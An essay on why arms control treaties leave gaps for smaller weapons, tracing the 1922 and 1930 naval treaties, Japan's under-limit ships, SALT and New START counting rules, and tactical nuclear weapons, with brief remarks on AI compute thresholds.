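# Why arms control regimes leave gaps for lower-threshold weapons, and whether AI rules do the same

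## What arms control treaties limit, and what counts as a gap

Arms control is military cooperation between states that might one day fight each other. They agree to cap, ban or restrict certain weapons so that war becomes less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), which catalogues treaties for the US Congress, defines the term similarly. Arms control treaties rarely cover every weapon that could do the damage they are meant to prevent, and some of the best-known omissions are smaller weapons.

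From the early 1970s Washington and Moscow signed a series of treaties limiting strategic nuclear weapons, those carried by intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles or heavy bombers. The last of these treaties, New START (2010), held each country to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). As Woolf points out in *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2020), none of the treaties limited tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for a battlefield or a theatre of war. New START lapsed in February 2026, and no talks on a successor have begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Neither kind of weapon is now limited by a US-Russian treaty, though strategic weapons were for most of the past half-century.

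The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped tanks and other heavy equipment and let inspectors check the numbers. No treaty caps cyber weapons, which are programs for breaking into computer systems or disrupting them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of arms control across 24 weapon technologies, records that states have considered limits on cyber weapons but agreed on none.

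At first glance this seems backwards, because a government is far more likely to break into a rival's computers than to send a tank division across the border, and a commander losing a battle would presumably use a small nuclear weapon before a large one.

### Two meanings of "lower-threshold"

A "lower-threshold" weapon can mean one that falls below the line at which a treaty starts to apply, or one that leaders would resort to earlier in a conflict. Tactical nuclear weapons seem to fit both the legal and the behavioural meaning, so it is easy to assume that the two always go together.

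People disagree about whether a lower-yield warhead makes nuclear war more likely, as the debate over the American W76-2 shows. The Navy had begun to deploy it by February 2020. The standard version has a yield of around 100 kilotons (the explosive force of 100,000 tons of TNT), while the W76-2 probably has less than 10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Low-Yield, Submarine-Launched Nuclear Warhead* (2021). Critics feared that officials would more readily consider using it. Supporters replied that it would make nuclear war less likely, because Russia could no longer hope that the United States would be unwilling to answer a small strike with a huge one. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Deploys New Low-Yield Nuclear Submarine Warhead* notes that advocates praised the weapon as more usable, even though the official review that proposed it denied that it would lower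 the nuclear threshold.

New START covered the W76-2 despite its low yield, which may make it more tempting to use. The warhead sits on a submarine-launched ballistic missile, so it is a strategic weapon, and the treaty limited the number of such warheads, not their yield.

A "lower-threshold weapon" here means one that is smaller or less destructive than those a treaty limits, and often, though not always, one that states would use sooner. A "gap" consists of weapons that fall outside a rule but can do the harm the rule aims to prevent. New START doesn't limit rifles, for example, but that isn't a gap. Whether tactical nuclear weapons are a gap depends on what the strategic treaties were for. They are a very large gap if the purpose was to prevent nuclear war, but mostly irrelevant if it was to stop either side from gaining an edge in an intercontinental exchange.

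### Three ways to draw the line

Some treaties set a threshold, a value of tonnage, range or yield above which the rule applies. The weakness of a threshold is that a designer can stop just short of it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for instance, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so a missile that flew 490 kilometres was legal. New START's figure of 1,550 is a ceiling on how many warheads a country may have, not a threshold that determines which warheads count.

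Other treaties, such as the 1990 treaty on forces in Europe, work from a list of weapon types. A list leaves out anything that nobody thought to name or that one side refused to include. Vaynman and Volpe recount that when the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans considered it a civilian craft and said no.

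The third approach is a purpose criterion, which bans something according to what it is for, whatever its size. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the countries that gave up nuclear weapons may enrich uranium for power stations but may not make it into a bomb of any size. The treaty banning chemical weapons also uses a purpose criterion. This approach leaves no threshold to stay below, but it gives inspectors the harder job of finding out what a plant is really doing.

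AI laws have added a new quantity to measure, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 10^26 FLOP in four months. Unlike a ship's tonnage, training compute describes how developers made the model, so nobody can determine it by inspecting the finished model.

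### Four explanations

Why would states leave small weapons out? There are four main candidates:

1. Small weapons are hard to verify. Verification is the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement.
2. They are hard to tell apart from civilian goods.
3. States find them useful and want to keep them.
4. The two sides' arsenals are unequal, so no limit looks fair to both.

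Political scientists have worked out the verification argument in most detail. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) begins by arguing that a state could prove its good faith by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere at any time, so states don't refuse to sign simply because cheating can't be detected. The problem is that the inspectors would see more than whether the state was complying.

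Their model has one state that is tempted to arm and another that watches it. In each period the first state can pay a cost *k* to arm in secret, with probability λ of success. Success brings it a gain *G*, compared with how it would fare if the deal collapsed. The deal itself is worth *S*, the total that both sides save by not arming or fighting. If the watcher spots an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability τ, the tempted state will keep its word when

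δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

where δ, a little below 1, discounts the future. The left side is what a cheat stands to lose and the right side is what it hopes to gain. (λ appears on the left because a successful attempt reveals itself.) Some invented numbers give the feel of it. With λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.1, *S* = 2, *G* = 10 and δ close to 1, the watcher needs a detection rate of about 39 per cent. If *G* doubles to 20, the rate has to be 94 per cent.

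Spies and satellites can sometimes detect cheating at the required rate on their own, in which case a deal needs no inspections. Otherwise it also needs inspectors, who will learn where the bases are, what shape the army is in and how to hit it. Past some degree of openness, the inspecting state would do better to attack or out-arm the other side than to keep the deal. The other side can see this coming and refuses. No deal is possible when catching a cheat takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

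Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein's life, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to prove that the weapons were gone would also have shown Washington how to attack or overthrow him.

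A weapon that is smaller, or that a state can make quickly at many sites, requires more intrusive inspection for the same chance of catching a cheat. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans, one on making bomb fuel and the other on turning that fuel into a bomb. Making the fuel requires a few large, slow plants, but turning it into a bomb is a small job that many military bases could host under cover of ordinary explosives testing. The second ban would need inspectors on all those bases, where a state keeps its other secrets.

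The evidence comes from Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together, these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures how much states spent in these rivalries, not how much of the spending a better inspection scheme would have prevented.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe take up the second explanation. Almost all military technology is "dual-use", meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so that alone can't explain why states control some weapons and not others. They split dual use into two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Integration is how widely armies and economies use the technology.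 An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little beyond nuclear matters, while an inspector at a drone factory may learn about much of the armed forces and a good deal of commercial engineering.

Poor distinguishability increases the amount of inspection a treaty needs, and high integration increases the damage that inspection does. Either problem alone is manageable, but together they create a "dead zone". The 24 technologies yield 29 cases because some changed character over time. The table gives examples from each group.

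| | Easy to tell from civilian versions | Hard to tell from civilian versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of verification | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Armoured vehicles, artillery, warships, machine guns: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space weapons since 1970: no agreements |

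Vaynman and Volpe score 23 of their 29 cases as strongly supporting their theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral, and none as counting against it. Such a clean result deserves some caution, since the same two people devised the theory and coded the cases. The cases that changed over time are more persuasive. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and a deal followed. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe say the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart. These explanations could both be right. For theirs, Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US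 intelligence estimate that describes those physical differences in detail.

The table shows that states have reached agreements over machine guns, as they have over modern firearms, so being small can't be enough to keep a weapon out of a treaty. But the dataset records whether any agreement touches a technology, not how much of it the agreement covers, and it counts export controls and terms that victors imposed on losers. It also treats nuclear technology as a single case, so it leaves out the difference between strategic and tactical warheads, where the puzzle began.

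Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military AI system looks much like a civilian one, and a state that disclosed its algorithms might reveal secrets about everything that runs on them. They suggest that states regulate what others do with such technology rather than try to limit who has it. Their 24 technologies exclude computers, which are not weapons, but in their online appendix they score high-performance computers the same way, as widely used and with military and civilian versions that are hard to tell apart.

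### Usefulness, inequality, and whether there is a pattern

The third explanation is that states refuse to limit weapons they want to keep, whether or not inspections could verify the limits. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, mocks the idea that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals (NIPP 2026). Russia, for example, says it refuses limits on tactical nuclear weapons because they offset NATO's stronger conventional forces.

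There are two decent replies. Coe and Vaynman point out that even a state bent on superiority should prefer to have it cheaply, through a deal that freezes its lead. Vaynman and Volpe note that states have failed to limit weapons that both sides would have been safer without, such as anti-satellite weapons. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on those between 1978 and 1989, and all of them failed. Neither reply fully answers the point, because a lead set by treaty is worth little to a government that expects to need the weapon next year.

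Unequal arsenals make it harder to agree on a limit, even when every state wants one. China turned down an American invitation to join nuclear talks, saying that it has far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia. Equal ceilings would require no cuts from China now and would allow it to build up, while a freeze would lock in its inferiority. Inspections are also riskier for the weaker party. Weisiger observes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that monitoring is harder to combine with security when nuclear forces are small.

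The four explanations differ in what should close the gap. If verification is the obstacle, better satellites or inspections should close it. If the problem is resemblance to civilian goods, a change in how armies build or deploy the weapon should help, as it did with rockets. If the weapons are exempt because they are useful, they should stay unrestricted until militaries no longer want them. If the cause is inequality between arsenals, the gap should depend on the ratio between them and have little to do with how big the weapons are.

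A sceptic could argue that small weapons are no more likely than large ones to escape limits. Arms control is rare for weapons of every size, so most small weapons would lack limits even if states treated them no differently. Many large weapons, including hypersonic missiles, also lack limits, while treaties have covered landmines and chemical shells. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), traces arms control to uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, according to New Books Network. That explanation doesn't depend on the size of the weapon. Tactical warheads and cyber tools may just be two famous cases that happen to fit the supposed pattern.

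The sceptic is right about the base rate, and two pairs of examples prove very little. But rarity can't explain why, within a single negotiation, the same two governments, with the same inspectors and suspicions, limited one sort of nuclear warhead for decades and not the other.

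## Naval treaties of 1922–1936 and the ships built just under the limits

The leading naval powers made a similar choice about ships half a century before the nuclear talks. In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped their battleships and aircraft carriers but did not limit the number of smaller warships. Warships are hard to hide and, as Vaynman and Volpe found, easy to tell from civilian ships, so two of the four explanations for gaps should hardly apply. The treaty still left a gap, and three of the five countries closed most of it in 1930.

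### What the Washington treaty capped

The treaty capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The British Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) lists the limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Carriers had separate limits of 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches, and apart from a few listed exceptions, no country could start building one for ten years.

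These totals covered only ships above a threshold. A warship counted as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or had a gun larger than 8 inches. Navies could build any number of ships at or below both figures. Aircraft carriers also counted only if they displaced more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones fell outside both totals.

The Americans had hoped to limit the smaller classes of warship too. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning 1994) traces the failure to submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of them, and Britain then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, its main defence against submarines. The United States might have persuaded France to accept less by guaranteeing its security, but would not do so. In December 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, settled for limiting each of the smaller ships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, with no cap on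 numbers. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not reflect each country's maritime interests and could not extend to other kinds of ship.

Governments left total cruiser numbers unlimited because they wanted the ships and couldn't agree on fair shares. Unequal battleship totals probably made the problem worse by giving weaker navies a reason to build the types of ship that the totals didn't cover. France and Japan used cruisers and submarines in the 1920s to make up for having fewer battleships, according to Pen & Sword's summary of *Warships After London*.

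### Treaty cruisers

A cruiser was a medium-sized warship that scouted for the battle fleet and raided or protected merchant shipping. By the First World War a typical one displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons. After 1922 all five navies built "treaty cruisers", with 8-inch guns and a displacement at or near 10,000 tons.

The treaty limit only partly explains why these ships were built. Fanning shows that the US Navy's planners had asked for ten 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, before the treaty. The Navy had few bases in the Pacific, so the planners wanted ships with room for fuel. They also admired the British Hawkins class, which displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. The negotiators later set the limit at the size the Americans already wanted, just above the biggest cruisers afloat.

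The limit's effect is easier to see in Britain, which wanted many cruisers and would have preferred small ones. Yet by July 1930 it had laid down no cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less since 1918, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament (23 July 1930). It had spent its money on large cruisers instead, and by late 1928 the British Empire had completed seven of 10,000 tons and was building six more (Hansard, 28 November 1928). The United States had completed none, but it was building eight and the Senate was considering fifteen more.

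The total number of cruisers was still falling. Britain had 112 in 1914 and 51 in 1928, while the American total went from 35 to 32. The competition was in large modern ships, whose designers had given up armour for speed. *Royal Navy Cruisers*, a 1931 newspaper report in Papers Past, cites a former British director of naval construction who thought that one well-placed salvo of 8-inch shells would put a treaty cruiser out of action.

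President Calvin Coolidge tried to stop the competition at a conference in Geneva in 1927, but France and Italy stayed away. The Americans proposed extending the battleship ratios to smaller classes, with about 250,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and Britain, while the British said they needed 70 cruisers to protect their trade, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019). A limit of 250,000 tons would allow only 25 treaty cruisers, or 70 ships averaging less than 3,600 tons, close to the smallest size at which anyone called a ship a cruiser. A low total suited a country that wanted a few big ships with long range, but not one with sea lanes all over the world. The talks broke down after six weeks.

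### London lowers the line

The London treaty of April 1930 avoided the problem by splitting cruisers into two groups according to gun size. The totals below, for the end of 1936, come from the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

| Tons allowed | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
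| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty allowed the Americans more heavy cruisers and the British more light ones, with their overall cruiser totals within 5 per cent of each other. France and Italy did not accept this part of it.

The treaty also capped the number of heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. The Americans had arrived with plans for 23, and the British dropped three planned ships, according to Papers Past's *First Lord Explains*. On 17 February 1937, weeks after the treaty expired, Hansard listed exactly 18, 15 and 12 completed or under construction. France and Italy had seven each. Closing this gap worked, at least for heavy cruisers while the treaty lasted.

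Limiting cruisers in 1930 did not require better verification. Neither the 1922 treaty nor the 1930 treaty provided for inspections, and governments mostly trusted one another's reports of the size and guns of their new ships. Difficulty of verification therefore can't explain why cruisers were left out in 1922. Between the two treaties, negotiators had found a division that both Britain and the United States could accept.

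The new treaty still exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. It also exempted those between 600 and 2,000 tons, provided they had no torpedoes, could not exceed 20 knots, and carried no more than four guns above 3 inches and none above 6.1 inches. These conditions make sense, because a slow gunboat without torpedoes is little threat to a fleet. But they didn't apply to ships of 600 tons or less, which a navy could arm with any weapons that fit and didn't have to report to the other parties.

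### A small carrier and a smaller torpedo boat

Japan had the lowest totals of the three and used both thresholds. In November 1929 it laid down the Ryujo, an aircraft carrier designed for about 8,000 tons to escape the Washington definition. Five months later, the London treaty redefined a carrier as any surface warship built solely to carry and operate aircraft, "whatever its displacement", and the Ryujo then counted against Japan's carrier limit of 81,000 tons.

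By that time the hull was under construction. Before launching it in 1931, the navy doubled the planned number of aircraft to 48 and added a second hangar on top of the first. The ship was barely stable in rough seas, according to Old Tokyo's *I.J.N. light aircraft carrier Ryujo, c. 1935*. The old threshold explains the small hull but not the second hangar, which the navy might well have wanted under any rule. Around 1936 a dockyard added ballast and bulges along the sides, and the standard displacement rose to about 10,400 tons.

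The Chidori-class torpedo boats were a more extreme attempt to build just under the limits. Japan wanted more destroyers than its 105,500-ton allowance permitted, so it cancelled a planned 1,000-ton type and ordered exempt vessels instead. Kobayashi's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru* lists the navy's demands for a 600-ton boat, which were a speed of 30 knots, a range of 3,000 miles, three 12.7-centimetre guns and four torpedo tubes. The guns and tubes amounted to roughly half the armament of Japan's largest destroyers. The navy planned twenty of these boats.

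The builders used welding and light alloys to save weight, but the first boat was still 30 tons too heavy, and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres higher than planned. During a trial at 28 knots, a moderate turn made it roll more than 30 degrees, and the crew called off the test. The dockyard fitted bulges to the sides, and the boat then passed.

### Why the Tomozuru capsized

When a ship leans over, buoyancy pushes up on the lower side while the ship's weight acts down through its centre of gravity. The sideways distance between these two forces is the righting arm. Naval Gazing (2018) gives a simple approximation for it:

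righting arm ≈ *GM* × sin(roll angle)

A ship's metacentric height, *GM*, is the distance from its centre of gravity up to the metacentre, a point fixed by the shape of the hull for small rolls. Putting weight high in the ship raises the centre of gravity and reduces *GM* by the same amount. Engines and fuel can go at the bottom, but guns and torpedo tubes have to go on deck. One more turret makes little difference on a big ship, but on the Chidori class the weapons made up more than a fifth of the displacement.

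*Pure loss of stability in stern quartering waves* (Umeda, Osugi and colleagues, 2019) puts the metacentric height (*GM*) of the Tomozuru, the third boat of the class, at about 0.70 metres when it capsized. At a 20-degree roll, that gives a righting arm of 24 centimetres. If the centre of gravity had been 30 centimetres lower, the righting arm would have been about 34 centimetres.

Bulges increase *GM* by widening the hull at the waterline, but they don't lower the guns. They also stop helping once the ship leans far enough to lift one out of the water. A ship with bulges can therefore seem steady in ordinary conditions but have little stability left when it rolls far.

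The Tomozuru capsized on 12 March 1934, sixteen days after completion, while returning from a night exercise in rough weather near Sasebo. A hundred of its crew died. The ship carried a full load of torpedoes and little fuel or water low in the hull to balance them. The navy's inquiry blamed excessive armament, too small a righting arm, and the loss of stability when the bulges left the water.

Umeda and colleagues later simulated the accident and found that the boat capsized only if their model included the effect of turning on rolling. The immediate cause seems to have been a sharp turn with waves coming from behind. This mostly adds to the navy's explanation, since the first boat's trials had already shown how far the original design leaned in a turn.

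The navy rebuilt the class with smaller guns, two torpedo tubes instead of four, and ballast. The boats lost two knots and nearly half their range. The navy also cancelled the other sixteen and replaced them with a new design, the 840-ton Otori class. At that size, with torpedo tubes and a speed of 30 knots, these ships qualified for neither exemption. The gap at 600 tons was real but much less useful than the Japanese planners had thought, because a hull that small could not safely carry the weapons they wanted.

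### Small ships and false figures

Japan could legally design a ship for 600 tons, just as a company can legally design an AI chip to meet an export limit. A ship could also legally weigh more at sea than its official tonnage, because the treaties measured standard displacement, which excluded fuel. A Chidori-class boat had a standard displacement of 535 tons and weighed 738 tons fully loaded.

Italy breached the treaty by declaring a standard displacement of 10,000 tons for its Zara-class cruisers, which actually displaced more than 11,000. Accurate measurement would have exposed that breach, but it would not have brought a torpedo boat that really displaced 535 tons under the treaty.

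### Were the treaties worth having?

The Washington treaty's stated aims included reducing "the burdens of competition in armament". By that standard, the gap that allowed the treaty cruisers was serious, because the ships were expensive. The 1931 newspaper report put the cost of 40 of them, for America, France, Italy and Japan, at £100 million.

The cancelled battleships would almost certainly have cost more than the heavy cruisers. The Washington treaty's scrapping tables list 31 capital ships that Japan, the United States and Britain were building or planning. The three countries converted a few of the hulls into aircraft carriers and abandoned the rest. At 35,000 tons each, the 31 ships would have totaled nearly 1.1 million tons. The 59 heavy cruisers that the five signatories had built or were building by early 1937 totaled 590,000 tons at most. The London treaty also extended the pause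 in battleship building to the end of 1936 for the three largest navies, which agreed to take nine more old ships out of service.

It is harder to say how much of this saving the treaties caused. Fanning doubts that the American public would have paid for a large building programme, and neither Britain nor Japan could easily afford a race. Some of the 31 ships might have been cancelled anyway to save money. But the same doubt applies to the treaties' drawbacks, because the US Navy had wanted large cruisers before the treaty and would probably have built some without it. On balance the treaties look like a good bargain, though the gap they left was expensive. Fanning quotes a description from the time that the race had slowed from "a fast gallop to a slow trot".

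The limits on total tonnage expired at the end of 1936. A successor treaty, signed that year without Japan, defined classes of warship down to small craft of 100 tons (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*), but it no longer capped how many ships a country could have.

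## Why strategic arms treaties left out tactical nuclear weapons

The first talks on limiting American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. The two governments soon found they disagreed widely about which weapons were "strategic", according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press).

As with cruisers in the 1920s, each side preferred a definition that suited its own geography. The Soviet Union wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. This would have included American "forward-based systems", chiefly short- and medium-range bombers in Europe or on aircraft carriers, but not the Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which couldn't reach the United States. The United States wanted to count only intercontinental weapons. It said its forward-based forces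 were there to offset those same Soviet missiles, and Russian Life (2007) explains that accepting the Soviet definition would have undercut American commitments to allies.

Neither side's definition covered battlefield weapons, which had the shortest ranges. An artillery shell fired from West Germany could not reach the Soviet Union, let alone cross an ocean.

The first agreement, SALT I, avoided the dispute in 1972 by freezing only the launchers of long-range ballistic missiles. When talks on SALT II began that November, the Soviets again asked to include forward-based systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev settled the matter at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country could have up to 2,400 intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Up to 1,320 of the missiles could carry several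 warheads aimed at separate targets.

American nuclear forces in Europe did not count towards these totals, nor did British or French nuclear forces. In return, the equal totals were not adjusted for the heavier payloads that Soviet missiles could carry. *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, published soon afterwards in the American journal *Daedalus*, lists both issues among those the deal resolved, but adds that the deal put no substantial controls on existing or planned strategic weapons.

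The next arguments were about weapons close to the new line. The Americans wanted to count a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, as a heavy bomber, and the Soviets refused. The two sides also disagreed about cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, and settled on a temporary ban on deploying ground- and sea-launched ones with ranges above 600 kilometres. SALT II also banned a Soviet intercontinental missile, the SS-16, because it shared parts with the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that remained legal, and the Americans would have struggled to tell the two apart.

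Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never came into force. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, but the United States stopped in 1986.

"Non-strategic" has since come to mean whatever the treaties left out. Brookings, an American think tank, has used it for every warhead whose delivery system New START did not limit and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not ban. The Backfire is still in this category half a century later. The Skyfall, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, is also in it because New START's list of weapon types did not cover it, even though American officials describe the missile as strategic.

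### What satellites could count

SALT I relied on "national technical means", which are satellites and other sensors that a country operates from outside the other's territory. Satellites could photograph missile silos, which are large, fixed and slow to build, and submarines in port, which have a known number of launch tubes. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. Analysts could then count the silos and tubes and compare the total with the limit.

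Satellite images can't show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone, so SALT I limited launchers but did not limit the number of warheads per missile. This mattered because the United States was already fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile attack several targets.

In 1972 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched ones, and had added none since 1967. The Soviet Union's intercontinental missile force grew from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks alone. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that the United States still led in warheads because of MIRVs. A treaty that did not limit warheads therefore offered both sides something.

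The number of warheads then grew enormously. According to figures the two governments exchanged for their next treaty, by September 1990 the United States had 1,672 long-range missiles, slightly fewer than in 1972, carrying 8,210 warheads. The Soviet intercontinental missile force had shrunk to 1,398 missiles, but these carried 6,612 warheads, compared with 2,450 on American intercontinental missiles. The United States had led in warheads in 1972, but the Soviets now led on land-based missiles, because they too had MIRVs and their larger missiles could carry more warheads.

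Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, agrees that the agreements of the 1970s eased the race in launchers but did nothing to restrain deployed warheads. This doesn't show that SALT I caused the growth in warheads, since the American MIRV programme began before the freeze, much as the US Navy's wish for big cruisers predated the Washington treaty. But a country that can't build more silos has an extra reason to put more warheads on each missile.

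Negotiators closed this gap in stages by changing the counting rule, the convention a treaty uses to convert what inspectors can see into the number it limits. Under SALT II, once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. START I, signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile and bomber a number of warheads and capped the total at 6,000.

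New START counted the actual warheads on each deployed missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two countries exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried, and inspectors could then choose a missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, each of which holds one warhead. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect secrets, but inspectors still had to be able to see how many there were. Each side could make 18 inspections of all kinds a year.

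This method did not work for bombers, because both countries normally keep their bombs and cruise missiles in storage. The negotiators used a fixed number instead, counting each bomber as one warhead, though a bomber can carry 16 to 20. Russia has about 60 heavy bombers, which would count as 60 warheads at most. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), an annual estimate by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that about 200 weapons are at the bomber bases and about 386 more in central storage are assigned to the same aircraft.

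### Warheads that launchers don't reveal

Most tactical nuclear weapons are hard to count by looking at their launchers. Nearly every Russian aircraft, ship or launcher that can fire a tactical nuclear weapon can also fire a conventional one, and as far as anyone outside Russia can tell, the warheads are stored in depots away from the launchers. A satellite can count the launchers but can't tell which have warheads assigned, and an inspector who opened one would normally find nothing nuclear inside. Nuclear artillery shells are even harder to track because the guns that fire them look like any other guns.

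The table gives the estimates from Kristensen and colleagues' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*.

| Russian non-strategic forces | Launchers or aircraft | Estimated warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Naval weapons | no figure | 767 |
| Land-based aircraft | 292 | 488 |
| Air, missile and coastal defence | 876 | 307 |
| Ground-launched missiles | 184 | 232 |
| Total | | 1,794 |

The number of launchers does not reliably indicate the number of warheads. Russia has 744 launchers for its main long-range air defence missiles but perhaps 200 nuclear warheads for them, while its 12 launchers for the new Oreshnik missile may have 72. Kristensen and colleagues say they have little confidence in their total of 1,794 warheads. They raised it from the previous year largely because US Strategic Command published a figure of "up to 2,000" in March 2026, not because they had seen Russia build more. For several years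 the US government's own estimate was 1,000 to 2,000.

A 2010 dispute in the United States shows how confusing reports of tactical nuclear deployments can be. Senator Jim Risch tried to stop a committee vote on New START, saying that he had "shocking information" that would undermine the treaty. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Russia had moved tactical warheads close to NATO countries. Lewis (2010), in *Russian Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, pointed out that the newspaper had used the same few phrases for warheads, missiles, missiles fitted with warheads, and the military units that handle them. His best guess was that Russia had begun to deploy Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, near St Petersburg with conventional ones.

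To verify a limit on tactical warheads, inspectors would have to enter the storage depots and count them. A government has good reason to refuse, because inspections would show a rival where it keeps its warheads, including its strategic reserve, and perhaps how to destroy them before anyone could load them. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between verifying a limit and keeping the weapons secure.

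Verification problems can't be the whole explanation. Negotiators could not verify bomber weapons either, so they adopted a counting rule. They could have counted every nuclear-capable fighter or Iskander launcher as one warhead. But heavy bombers are few and their main job is nuclear, whereas the fighters and launchers do most of the conventional fighting in a war. Capping them would have limited conventional forces too, so a counting rule would have constrained both militaries much more than the bomber rule did.

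### Why armies wanted them

During the Cold War, NATO expected the Soviet Union and its allies to have more tanks and troops in Europe, and it planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war. Battlefield nuclear weapons made that threat more believable, because an American president might hesitate to destroy Moscow over a defeat in West Germany. In 1982, Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation at SALT I, and three other former American officials argued in *Foreign Affairs* for giving up first use, but NATO kept the policy.

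When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia became the side with weaker conventional forces, and it now gives this as its reason for refusing limits. Its official policy also allows nuclear use in a conventional war. The 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", but the 2024 version requires only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Kristensen and colleagues think this could mean a lower threshold for use, but say it's unclear whether the Russian military has changed its plans.

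Strategic stability may increase the demand for smaller weapons. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that the more stable the balance of strategic forces, the less stable the balance at lower levels of violence, an idea now called the stability-instability paradox. Suppose two countries can each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Neither will start an all-out war, and each knows the other won't. A threat to answer a border raid or a small invasion with an all-out strike is then hard to believe, so a small war looks safer to start. Each side will therefore want weapons for fighting or deterring small wars.

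If this is right, a treaty that stabilises strategic forces but leaves out tactical weapons makes the tactical weapons more valuable. Snyder also saw the opposite possibility. A small war between nuclear powers might grow step by step into a large one, and fear of this could deter the small war too.

American policy in 2026 looks much like the paradox in practice. The Pentagon is planning guidance that gives tactical weapons a bigger role and may rely less on strategic forces to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other, and argued for limited nuclear options in proportion to limited American stakes. Supporters of a larger arsenal disagree because they think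 threats to use tactical weapons are believable only from a country with strategic superiority.

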